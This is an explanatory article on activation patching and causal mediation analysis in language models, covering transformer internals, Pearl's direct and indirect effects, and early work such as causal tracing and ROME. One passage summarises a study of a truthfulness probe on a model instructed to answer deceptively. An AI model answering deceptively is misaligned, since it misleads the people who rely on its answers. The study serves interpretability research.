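# Activation patching and causal mediation analysis, from internal states to reasoning text

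## How a language model computes an answer, and what an intervention is

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves some of the numbers it computes along the way. The researcher then runs it on a second input, overwrites the corresponding numbers with the saved ones, and measures how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for the technique, including causal tracing and interchange intervention.

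The logic comes from causal mediation analysis, a part of causal inference used to estimate how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. For example, an epidemiologist might estimate how much of a drug's effect on heart attacks comes from its effect on blood pressure. In a neural network, the cause is the input, the outcome is the output, and the mediator is an internal state. More recently, researchers have applied the same logic to the reasoning text that many language models generate before they answer. The two cases differ because of how a language model generates text.

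### From tokens to logits

A language model operates on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers that initially represents the token, and combines it with information about the token's position. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" to show why these initial vectors are not enough. If the input stops at "cabinet", the correct next token is "are", because "keys" is plural. But the model predicts the next token from the vector at the position of "cabinet", a singular noun. The model therefore has to move the information that "keys" is plural to that position.

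That happens inside a transformer, the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, from 12 in small models to 96 or more in large ones, and each layer contains a set of attention heads and an MLP block. At every token position there is one running vector, the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back to it. If h is the stream before a layer, then (leaving out a rescaling step that keeps the numbers in range):

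h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own. It is just the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far, and whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. The additive structure matters for patching, because the output of a single head is a separate term in a sum. A researcher can swap that one term, leave the other terms as they were, and let the later layers respond.

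Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. From the stream at each position a head computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it compares the query at i with the key at every position up to and including i, and converts the resulting scores into weights α that sum to one. Its output is the weighted sum of the values:

aᵢ = αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢᵢvᵢ

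Another matrix then maps this result to the width of the stream. The values carry the information, and the weights determine which positions it comes from. In the example, a head whose query at "cabinet" matches the key at "keys" could copy the information that "keys" is plural to the position of "cabinet". A mask sets the weight of every later position to zero, so information cannot move to earlier positions, and only the last position has access to the whole text.

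The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, also called the feedforward layer, works on each position separately. It expands the position's vector, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and projects the result back to the original size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, associates MLP blocks with transforming features and retrieving facts, and attention with routing information between tokens.

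Researchers call all these intermediate numbers activations. The model computes them afresh for every text, while its weights stay fixed after training. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. For a ten-token prompt, recording the stream alone once after each layer produces about 1.3 million numbers.

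After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the logits as a sum of contributions, one from each attention head, one from each MLP block and one from the starting vector. They can do this because the stream is a sum of these parts and matrix multiplication distributes over sums.

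Patching experiments often track the logit difference between two candidate answers, here logit(are) − logit(is). It has a direct reading in terms of probability:

p(are) / p(is) = e^(logit(are) − logit(is))

A difference of zero makes the two verbs equally likely, and a difference of 2 makes "are" about 7.4 times as likely as "is", whatever probability the remaining tokens have. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this measure to the alternatives for two reasons. First, it isolates the choice between the two verbs, because a component that raises both logits equally, for example by favouring verbs in general, leaves the difference unchanged. Second, it fits the way the network adds up its components' contributions to the logits. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability, but it contributes the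 same amount to the logit difference in both cases.

### From one token to a chain of thought

A forward pass is one run through the model's layers. It produces probabilities for the next token only. With the same weights and tokens, it produces the same numbers every time.

In practice, though, users of commercial services often get varying results even with every random choice switched off. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to the way servers process many requests together. The size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding makes (a + b) + c differ slightly from a + (b + c). A researcher who controls the machine and the batch can repeat a pass exactly, which someone sending prompts to a busy server generally cannot do.

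The only deliberate randomness comes after the forward pass, in a step called sampling. The software draws one token according to the probabilities (or takes the most probable one), appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. Two continuations of the same prompt can diverge at any token where more than one choice has a substantial probability, and from then on the model computes on different inputs.

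When a model reasons before answering, this loop produces a chain of thought, often hundreds or thousands of tokens long. Each token becomes part of the input to all later passes, including the pass that produces the answer. Because the chain of thought is both an output of the model and an input to its answer, it is a candidate mediator between the prompt and the answer.

Attention flows one way, so adding a token at the end changes nothing at earlier positions. Their keys and values stay valid, and the software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing the entire text for each new token. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes two phases. The model first processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. At each later step, it processes only the newest token, adds that token's key and value to the cache, and compares its query with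 all the stored keys. Old queries are not needed again. The cache takes up more memory with every token, and *BeaconKV* (2026) treats this growth as a major bottleneck for reasoning models.

When a model generates a token, it uses the cached keys and values from earlier positions, which can hold intermediate results that do not appear in the text. For a given model, the text determines the entire cache, so deleting the cache and running the same text again would reproduce it, apart from rounding. A researcher can therefore intervene on a chain of thought in two ways. Editing a sentence and letting the model recompute changes both the words and the internal states that depend on them. Overwriting an activation without changing the words puts the model in a state that the text alone would not have produced, and if the altered keys and values stay in the cache, they can affect every later token.

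### Reading a state and changing it

The older way to study activations is to read them with a probe, usually a linear classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the activations at one place in the network. For example, a probe on the stream at "cabinet" might predict whether the subject of the sentence is singular or plural. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but later layers may not use it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, names this disconnect between the probe and the original model as a main limitation of the method. The probe may also have picked up a correlate of the property instead of the property itself.

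To find out whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to change the activation and watch the output. One way is to delete the direction the probe depends on. If w is the probe's direction and h the activation, the edited activation is

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which leaves everything else in h as it was. If the model's behaviour then deteriorates, the deleted information probably contributed to it. Barez and colleagues warn that the reverse does not follow: behaviour can survive the deletion because the network holds the same information somewhere else.

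Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, show that a probe can rely on features that have little effect on the model's answers. They studied a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model, which was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. Using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation into many simpler features, they ranked features by how strongly the probe weighted them and by how sensitive the model's True/False margin was to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists. Removing 16 of these shared features flipped 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, although it changed the probe's output far more, and removing random features flipped 1%. Some of the gap between the shared and probe-only features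 is expected, because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the output they then measured. The gap also narrowed, to 12% against 8.5%, when they ranked features on one half of the data and tested on the other. It is therefore less informative than the weak effect of the features the probe weights most.

Patching can also change a model's answer where probes find little information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from object tokens, yet patching those tokens changed the model's answer. In the final layer, probes could read the count easily, but patching no longer had any effect.

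The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation that causal inference uses for this distinction. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X happens to equal x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when someone sets X to x and lets everything downstream respond. The two can differ widely. For example, rain is more likely when people are carrying umbrellas, but handing out umbrellas does not change the probability of rain.

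Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, carry the notation over to neural networks by treating the network's own computation as the causal graph. Every component is a node, and the nodes between input and output are potential mediators. Let m be some measure of the output, such as the logit difference, and let z be a component whose value on input x is z₁. The effect of setting it to z₂ is then

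m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Activation patching takes z₂ from another run. In the running example, x is "The keys to the cabinet", z is the output of one attention head at the last position, and z₂ is the output of that head on "The key to the cabinet". If the preference for "are" over "is" shrinks after the swap, the head helps carry the subject's grammatical number. Pearl's definitions of direct and indirect effects make this more precise. An experimenter can run the same pass twice with a single component changed, whereas a medical researcher can never observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Because the pass is deterministic, each term in the formula is one exact number.

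A chain of thought allows the same kind of operation on paper. A researcher can write do(reasoning = r), where r is text from another run, paste r in after the prompt and let the model continue. The answer, however, now depends on sampling, so one continuation settles little and the comparison has to be between averages over many. Northeastern University's *Week 5*, a teaching page on causal methods, gives the general form of such a comparison, the average causal effect:

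E[Y | do(X = x₁)] − E[Y | do(X = x₀)]

where E stands for the average outcome. The pasted text may also be something the model would hardly ever have generated after that prompt, and the model may go on to contradict it or to generate the missing idea again. What can a researcher learn by copying part of one run into another, and does it still hold when that part is text?

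## Direct and indirect effects

Activation patching runs a network on one input but replaces one of its intermediate values with the value from another input. Epidemiologists and statisticians had already defined the same kind of mixed condition for people, to divide a cause's effect into direct and indirect parts.

Social scientists had long made this division with linear equations, a practice that Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, traces to Sewall Wright's path analysis in the 1920s. Suppose a treatment A raises a mediator M by α, each unit of M raises the outcome Y by γ, and A also raises Y by β without involving M. The indirect effect is then αγ, the direct effect is β, and the total is β + αγ. This arithmetic works only if each effect has the same size regardless of the other variables' values. If Y requires both A and M, the treatment has no effect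 when M is absent and a large effect when M is present, so there is no single β to estimate.

The definitions that replaced the linear ones come mainly from *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) and *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001). These definitions apply even when the treatment and the mediator interact.

### Controlled and natural effects

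In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, for which patients tend to take aspirin. The aspirin may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. Here A is the drug, M is the amount of aspirin a patient takes, and Y is recovery. A health service deciding whether to offer the drug needs to know its total effect when patients take aspirin as they normally would.

A doctor deciding whether patients on the drug should take aspirin needs something else: the drug's effect at a chosen dose of aspirin, the same for everybody. Write Y(a, m) for the outcome when someone sets the treatment to a and the mediator to m, and let a′ be the baseline value of the treatment, here no drug. The controlled direct effect at dose m is

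CDE(m) = Y(a, m) − Y(a′, m)

Suppose the manufacturer finds a way to stop the drug from causing headaches and wants to know whether the drug will still work. Fixing every patient's aspirin at the same dose m does not answer this, because patients also take different amounts of aspirin for reasons unrelated to the drug. The manufacturer needs the drug's effect when each patient takes as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. Pearl calls this the natural direct effect.

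A treatment can have a natural direct effect of zero and a positive controlled direct effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only for the headaches a drug causes, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero for this patient, because without the drug they would take no aspirin, and the drug doesn't work without it. The controlled direct effect at a normal dose of aspirin is positive. Both values are correct, so the doctor should recommend taking aspirin with the drug, and the manufacturer should expect a version that doesn't cause headaches to fail for this patient.

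Indirect effects have no controlled version. The controlled direct effect isolates the direct path by holding aspirin constant, which blocks the path through aspirin. Isolating the indirect effect in the same way would require blocking the direct path, but that path has no variable to hold constant. Holding the drug constant does not help, because then the drug cannot change how much aspirin people take. A researcher could vary aspirin intake independently of the drug, but that would measure only how aspirin affects recovery and leave out how much aspirin the drug causes people to take.

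The natural version avoids this difficulty. The researcher withholds the drug and gives each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken on the drug. Any change in recovery then comes from the extra aspirin, because the drug is absent and cannot act directly.

### Splitting the total effect

M(a′) is the value the mediator takes when the treatment is a′. Y(a, M(a′)) is then the outcome when the treatment is a but the mediator has the value it would have had under a′. Statisticians call this a nested counterfactual, because one hypothetical quantity sits inside another. It is easiest to read from the inside out. If a is taking the drug and a′ is not taking it, M(a′) is the amount of aspirin the patient would take without the drug, and Y(a, M(a′)) is how the patient would do on the drug with that amount of aspirin.

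Two treatment values and two mediator values give four outcomes, and every effect is a comparison among them:

- Total effect: TE = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a′))
- Pure direct effect: PDE = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a′))
- Pure indirect effect: PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a′))
- Total indirect effect: TIE = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′))
- Interaction: INT = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′, M(a′))

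For a population, each outcome becomes an average over people. PDE is another name for the natural direct effect. PIE starts from the untreated condition and changes only the mediator, while TIE starts from the treated condition and sets only the mediator back. Adding up the terms gives two identities:

TE = PDE + PIE + INT

TIE = PIE + INT

A small example shows how much PIE and TIE can differ. Let Y = 2A + 3M + 4AM, and let the mediator equal the treatment, M = A. The treatment goes from 0 to 1, so M(0) = 0 and M(1) = 1.

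| Outcome | A | M | 2A + 3M + 4AM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(0, M(0)) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y(0, M(1)) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Y(1, M(0)) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Y(1, M(1)) | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The total effect is 9 − 0 = 9. Changing only the mediator gives PIE = 3, and changing only the treatment gives PDE = 2. These add up to 5. The remaining 4 is the interaction, 9 − 2 − 3 + 0, which comes from the term 4AM and appears only when A and M are both 1. Setting the mediator back to 0 in the treated condition removes both the mediator's own 3 and the interaction's 4, so TIE = 9 − 2 = 7. With the mediator fixed at m, the controlled direct effect is 2 + 4m, which is 2 at m = 0 and 6 at m = 1.

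The share of the total effect that passes through the mediator is a third by PIE and 78% by TIE. In the 2014 paper, Pearl treats these as answers to different questions. PIE measures how much of the response the mediator can produce alone, so it concerns whether mediation is sufficient. Whether mediation is necessary is measured by TIE, which is how much of the response disappears if the mediator cannot react to the treatment. Without interaction the two are equal, as in the linear case, where both are αγ.

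The interaction can also be the entire effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells an example from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins have any effect alone, so PDE and PIE are both zero. The interaction is negative if either the drug or the aspirin alone would cure a patient and having both adds nothing. In that case PDE = 1, PIE = 1, TE = 1 and INT = −1. TIE is then zero, even though the aspirin, which is the mediator, could have cured the patient alone.

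The term "natural indirect effect" has two meanings. Pearl uses it for PIE, which holds the treatment at its baseline. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, use it for TIE, as do Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. The latter study activation patching and chose this convention because experiments that estimate TIE are more common. The convention is convenient because TE = PDE + TIE exactly. Pearl objects that it mixes directions, since TE and PDE describe a change from untreated to treated, whereas TIE is the pure indirect effect of the opposite change with its sign flipped. In the worked example, going from A = 1 to A = 0 has a pure indirect effect of 2 − 9 = −7, so TIE is 7, whereas PIE is 3. A reader who meets "natural indirect effect" in a paper therefore has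 to check which value of the treatment the formula holds fixed.

### What a trial on people cannot observe

Even ordinary treatment effects involve an outcome that nobody sees. *Problem of causal inference*, a textbook section, describes a patient, Joyce, who would live four more years with the standard treatment and one more year with a new operation. If she gets the standard treatment, her doctors never learn how long she would have lived with the operation. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, a phrase usually credited to Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. Randomised trials get around it by comparing the average outcome in a treated group with the average in a comparable untreated group. The difference is the average total effect.

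This solution fails for Y(a, M(a′)) because that outcome occurs in neither group. The researcher can observe how much aspirin treated patients take on the drug, but not how much each of them would have taken without it. To observe that, the researcher would have to withhold the drug, and the patient would no longer be in the treated group.

Randomising the aspirin as well does not solve the problem. Suppose half of all patients would take aspirin even without the drug, and the drug cures half of all patients if they take aspirin and nobody if they do not. A trial can measure both fractions precisely, but not how much the two groups overlap. The average of Y(a, M(a′)) is the share of patients who would take aspirin without the drug and whom the drug would cure if they took aspirin. This share is one half if the two groups are the same people and zero if they have no one in common. Robins and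 Greenland proved more generally in 1992 that when the treatment and the mediator interact, even a trial that randomises both the treatment and an intervention blocking the mediator's effect cannot separate direct from indirect effects.

In principle, one experiment would work. A researcher could withhold the drug, record the patient's aspirin intake, return the patient to their original state, then give the drug with the recorded amount of aspirin and observe the outcome. But Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, point out that it is usually impossible to "return each subject to their pre-intervention state", most obviously if the outcome is death. According to Pearl's 2014 paper, this limitation led researchers to abandon natural effects for nine years.

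### The assumptions that fill the gap

Pearl revived the subject in 2001 by showing what a researcher would have to assume to estimate these effects anyway. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) sets out the assumptions. The first three rule out hidden common causes: of treatment and outcome, of mediator and outcome, and of treatment and mediator. Each has to hold among people who share the same measured background characteristics. Randomisation can secure all of these. The remaining assumption is cross-world independence:

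Y(a, m) is independent of M(a′), for every m

In the drug example, this means that the amount of aspirin a person would take without the drug is unrelated to how well that person would do on the drug at any fixed dose of aspirin. The name refers to the two worlds involved, one with the drug and one without it. If all four assumptions hold, and leaving background characteristics out of the notation, the average of the mixed outcome is

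E[Y(a, M(a′))] = Σₘ E[Y | A = a, M = m] · P(M = m | A = a′)

The right side of the formula uses only ordinary data. It takes the average recovery on the drug at each dose of aspirin and weights it by how common that dose is without the drug. For the patients above, this gives ½ × ½ = ¼, which is correct only if the two halves of the population overlap as they would by chance.

The assumption fails if the treatment affects another variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome. Suppose the drug disturbs sleep, and poor sleep makes people take more aspirin and recover more slowly. Then M(a′) depends on how a person would sleep without the drug, and Y(a, m) depends on how the same person would sleep with it. People who sleep badly in one condition probably tend to sleep badly in the other. Measuring sleep does not solve the problem, because researchers can observe each person's sleep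 in only one condition. Causal theorists call such a variable a recanting witness, and transformers have many of them because of the residual stream.

Andrews and Didelez show that the assumption can also fail without any such variable. In their example, knee replacement is the treatment, walking speed is the mediator and quality of life is the outcome. A hypothetical gene damages the natural knee joint and worsens scarring after surgery. Without surgery, the gene slows people's walking. With surgery, it can't affect their walking because the joint is artificial, but it lowers their quality of life through scarring. No common cause links walking speed to quality of life within either condition, so studying either group would not reveal a problem. The assumption still fails because a person's walking speed without surgery predicts their quality of life with it.

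They also simulated data from this kind of model. In one case with a yes-or-no outcome, the true natural direct effect was −0.055 and the formula gave −0.017. Without the cross-world assumption, the same observable data allowed any value from −0.424 to 0.566. The formula's error was small in absolute terms, but most of its apparent precision came from the assumption.

Avoiding the assumption also has drawbacks. If the treatment and the mediator never interact, the direct effect is the same at every level of the mediator, and a trial that controls both can measure it. But researchers must know in advance that INT is zero for every individual. They can also redefine the question by giving each patient an amount of aspirin drawn at random from what people take without the drug, rather than the amount that patient would take without it. The resulting interventional effects need no cross-world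 assumption, and an experiment can test them. But for the patients above, this procedure gives ¼ regardless of the true overlap, so it no longer describes what would happen to those patients. Andrews and Didelez add that interventional direct and indirect effects may not sum to the total effect.

### Whether an untestable quantity means anything

Some statisticians argue that because no experiment can produce Y(a, M(a′)), no experiment can show an estimate of it to be wrong, and so a theory that delivers such estimates is not scientific. Robins and Richardson support part of this objection with a constructed case in which the formula for the pure direct effect gives the wrong answer. Experiments on the treatment, the mediator and the outcome could not reveal the error, because the data satisfy every prediction that such experiments could check.

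Pearl replied with a scenario in which the quantity becomes observable. Suppose that a company will soon sell cigarettes without nicotine, that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that nothing else in cigarettes affects blood pressure. People who smoke the new cigarettes will then have the blood pressure of non-smokers but still suffer the other harms of smoking. Their rate of heart attacks is the average of Y(smoking, M(not smoking)), the quantity that supposedly had no empirical content. Researchers can estimate it from data on ordinary smokers before the new cigarettes go on sale and check the estimate afterward.

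Robins and Richardson accept the example and explain why it works. The scenario splits smoking into two treatments, nicotine and everything else, which always occurred together in the past but which a manufacturer can separate. The nested counterfactual then becomes the outcome of an ordinary intervention that removes one treatment and keeps the other, and the formula follows even from causal models that do not assume cross-world independence. But the scenario also depends on assumptions about what nicotine does and does not affect, and the formula can fail if they are false. Robins and Richardson describe a variant in which hidden common causes invalidate the formula.

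The reply therefore justifies natural effects for treatments whose components can be separated. Pearl's headache drug qualifies if the manufacturer can remove the ingredient that causes headaches without changing anything else about the drug. Knee replacement is much harder, because the test would need an operation with every consequence of the real one except the change in walking speed. Pearl also argues more broadly that researchers routinely rely on untestable assumptions about hidden common causes, and that these are not very different from cross-world independence. That is fair for observational studies but less convincing for randomised trials, where randomisation justifies the other assumptions but not cross-world independence. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) still calls it the most controversial of the assumptions that mediation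 analysis uses to rule out hidden dependence.

### The same input under every condition

For a neural network, the impossible experiment is routine. In the earlier "cabinet" example, the plural sentence is the treatment and the singular one is the baseline, M is the output of the attention head, and Y is the logit difference between "are" and "is". Four forward passes fill in the whole table:

- the singular sentence, unchanged, gives Y(a′, M(a′));
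- the plural sentence, unchanged, gives Y(a, M(a));
- the singular sentence with the head's output from the plural run gives Y(a′, M(a));
- the plural sentence with the head's output from the singular run gives Y(a, M(a′)).

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compute TE, PDE, PIE and INT for transformer components from these four passes. Because the same network with the same weights has run in both conditions, the researcher never has to guess how the outcome in one goes together with the mediator in the other. Restarting the pass returns the network to its earlier state, and the calculation does not need to assume cross-world independence.

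In a network, each pair of prompts has its own TE, PIE and INT, so a researcher can see how these effects vary before averaging them. In a drug trial, an average total effect of 3 could mean that the drug helps every patient by 3, or that it helps half of them by 6 and the rest not at all.

Determinism does not remove the interaction between the treatment and the mediator, so the pure indirect effect (PIE) and the total indirect effect (TIE) are still different quantities. A researcher who patches an attention head has to decide which to measure. The method also requires repeating the run exactly, which is possible with a single forward pass but not with a chain of thought sampled token by token.

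## How activation patching began

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers in three lines of work arrived at the operation now usually called activation patching. Some wanted to measure how much of a bias passes through each part of a language model, others wanted to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm, and a third group wanted to find where a model stores facts.

Researchers had changed internal states before then. The survey by Mueller and colleagues describes experiments from 2017 and 2018 that forced single neurons on or off, or used a probe's gradients to adjust a network's activations. The researchers constructed the new values in those experiments. The later work took its values from another run of the same network, as the definitions of natural direct and indirect effects require.

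### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied Pearl's definitions to GPT-2, a family of language models from OpenAI. They gave the model prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. For this prompt, the probabilities were 3.1% and 22.4%, so the odds of "he" against "she" were 3.1/22.4 = 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" gave 31.5% and 2.4%, or odds of 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change:

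TE = 13.1/0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

To measure the indirect effect, Vig and colleagues kept "nurse" in the prompt but set one neuron at that word's position to the value it takes when the prompt contains "man" instead. Their measure is the pure indirect effect divided by the baseline odds. To measure the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" in the prompt and held the neuron at its "nurse" value. They ran this experiment on 2,873 prompts, made from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. For stereotypically male professions, they substituted "woman" instead of "man".

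A second experiment treated attention heads as mediators, using sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The stereotypical continuation, "was caring", makes "she" the nurse, while the alternative, "was screaming", makes "she" the farmer. The researchers changed "she" to "he" and transferred a head's attention weights at that word from one run to the other. They did not change the values at each position, so the experiment tested the effect of where the head attends.

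They described the effects as sparse, synergistic and decomposable. In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, 10 of the 144 heads were enough to match the indirect effect of changing all of them. But many of the other heads reduced the effect, so matching the total takes fewer heads than explaining everything the heads do. About 4% of the neurons were enough to match the effect of all neurons, and more than half of these were in the word's starting vector or the first layer. That is less surprising than it sounds, because replacing the entire starting vector of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as changing the word.

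The synergy appeared among neurons. In the same model, their separate indirect effects added up to 4.0, but changing them all at once had an effect of 112.3. Some of this gap could come from measuring effects as ratios. If ten components each double the odds, their separate effects of 1 add up to 10, but together they multiply the odds by 1,024, an effect of 1,023. But Vig and colleagues report that their results held up under other measures of bias. For attention heads, by contrast, the sum of the separate effects was within about 11% of the joint effect in every version of GPT-2.

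For the heads, the direct and indirect effects also added up to roughly the total effect, which need not happen in a nonlinear network. This means the interaction between the prompt and the heads was small. For all neurons at once, the sum is exact but uninformative, because changing every neuron at the profession's position has the same result as changing the profession.

### Swaps that test an algorithm

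Also in April 2020, Geiger, Richardson and Potts published *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, whose experiments had a different aim. They studied BERT, a Google language model, on the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. "Dance" implies "move", but negation reverses the relation, so "not move" implies "not dance". A short algorithm solves every example in their dataset by finding the relation between the two words that differ, storing it in a variable, and reversing it if the sentences contain "not".

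After ordinary training, BERT correctly answered 94.4% of the examples without negation but only 2.2% of those with it, so it was apparently ignoring "not". After further training on negated sentences, it scored 90% on negated sentences whose word pairs it had not seen negated. But a model can give correct answers without following the algorithm. If BERT follows it, some internal vector should store the relation between the two words, and replacing that vector with one from an example with the opposite relation should reverse the answer. The three researchers found behaviour that matched the algorithm on large subsets of the dataset, but not all of it, which is why the title includes the word "partially".

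They called the operation an interchange intervention. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain it with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y, stores the result at some location L, and then adds z. To test this, a researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the contents of L with those from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Other hypotheses often predict other numbers:

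| Contents of L | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| x | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| x + y | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| x + z | 4 + 2 + 6 = 12 |
| x + y + z | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 |

The third and fourth rows show why one swap is not enough. To pass the test, the network and the algorithm must agree for every pair of inputs. If they do, and the corresponding test for z also succeeds, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, which means every intervention on one of the algorithm's variables has a counterpart in the network with the same result.

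Vig and colleagues measured how far the output moves when a component changes, whereas an interchange intervention tests whether the output becomes the particular answer that the algorithm predicts. In the example above, an output of 9 would be a large effect but would refute the hypothesis.

In their main case study, the 2021 team tested networks on a harder inference task, with several quantifiers and negations per sentence. A BERT model solved 88% of the test examples and partly matched the structure of the algorithm that had generated the correct labels. An LSTM, an older kind of network, solved 46% and showed no such structure. This shows that the method can distinguish a network that has learned the task from one that has not. A more demanding test would be to distinguish two successful networks that use different algorithms.

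Later work extended the method. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) used the test as a training objective, so that a network learns to respond to swaps as the algorithm does. A network may also spread one variable over many neurons that each contribute to other variables, so swapping whole neurons would change several variables at once. To address this, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) converts the network's state to new coordinates, makes the swap there, and then converts it back.

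Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) set out the general theory in *Causal Abstraction*, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They define when a simple causal model counts as an accurate simplification of a detailed one, and they allow for approximate matches. A common score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the simple model predicts.

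### Tracing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where a language model stores a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. They credit Vig and colleagues with showing that mediation analysis suits this kind of question. Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs:

- In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its internal states.
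- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
- In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put back one saved state, at one token and one layer. Everything after that point runs as normal.

The indirect effect of a state is the probability of "Seattle" in the restoration run minus its probability in the corrupted run. This is again a pure indirect effect, with the noisy prompt as the baseline.

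The noise must be large enough to disrupt the correct answer, because otherwise there is nothing to restore. Meng and colleagues used three times the standard deviation of the model's starting vectors. Over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) knew, this lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The largest average recovery from restoring a single state was 8.7 points, nearly half of the total, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject ("le" in "Space Needle"). States in the final layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, which is expected because they come immediately before the prediction.

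At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs in about ten neighbouring layers together recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Restoring a single layer's MLP or attention output had almost no effect, so the method identified a range of layers rather than one.

Meng and colleagues then tested whether the restored states act through the MLPs. They restored a state while holding that token's later MLP outputs at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of it. Freezing attention outputs instead had a much smaller impact. They concluded that the middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

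To test this, they changed a model's weights. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one matrix W in an MLP layer as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key k represents the subject, and the researchers search for a value v that makes the model give a new answer, such as Paris for the Space Needle. They then replace W with a matrix Ŵ for which

Ŵk = v

while disturbing the other stored associations as little as possible. On a standard set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. It also generalised to rephrased questions, which suggested that tracing had found the right place.

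### Editing where tracing finds nothing

If that reasoning is correct, an edit should work best in the layers where tracing locates the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Tracing located many facts in layers well outside the range that ROME and a related method edit, yet the edits still worked. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero.

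They also tried to predict the success of each edit. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer they tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to predict. But tracing also added little with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

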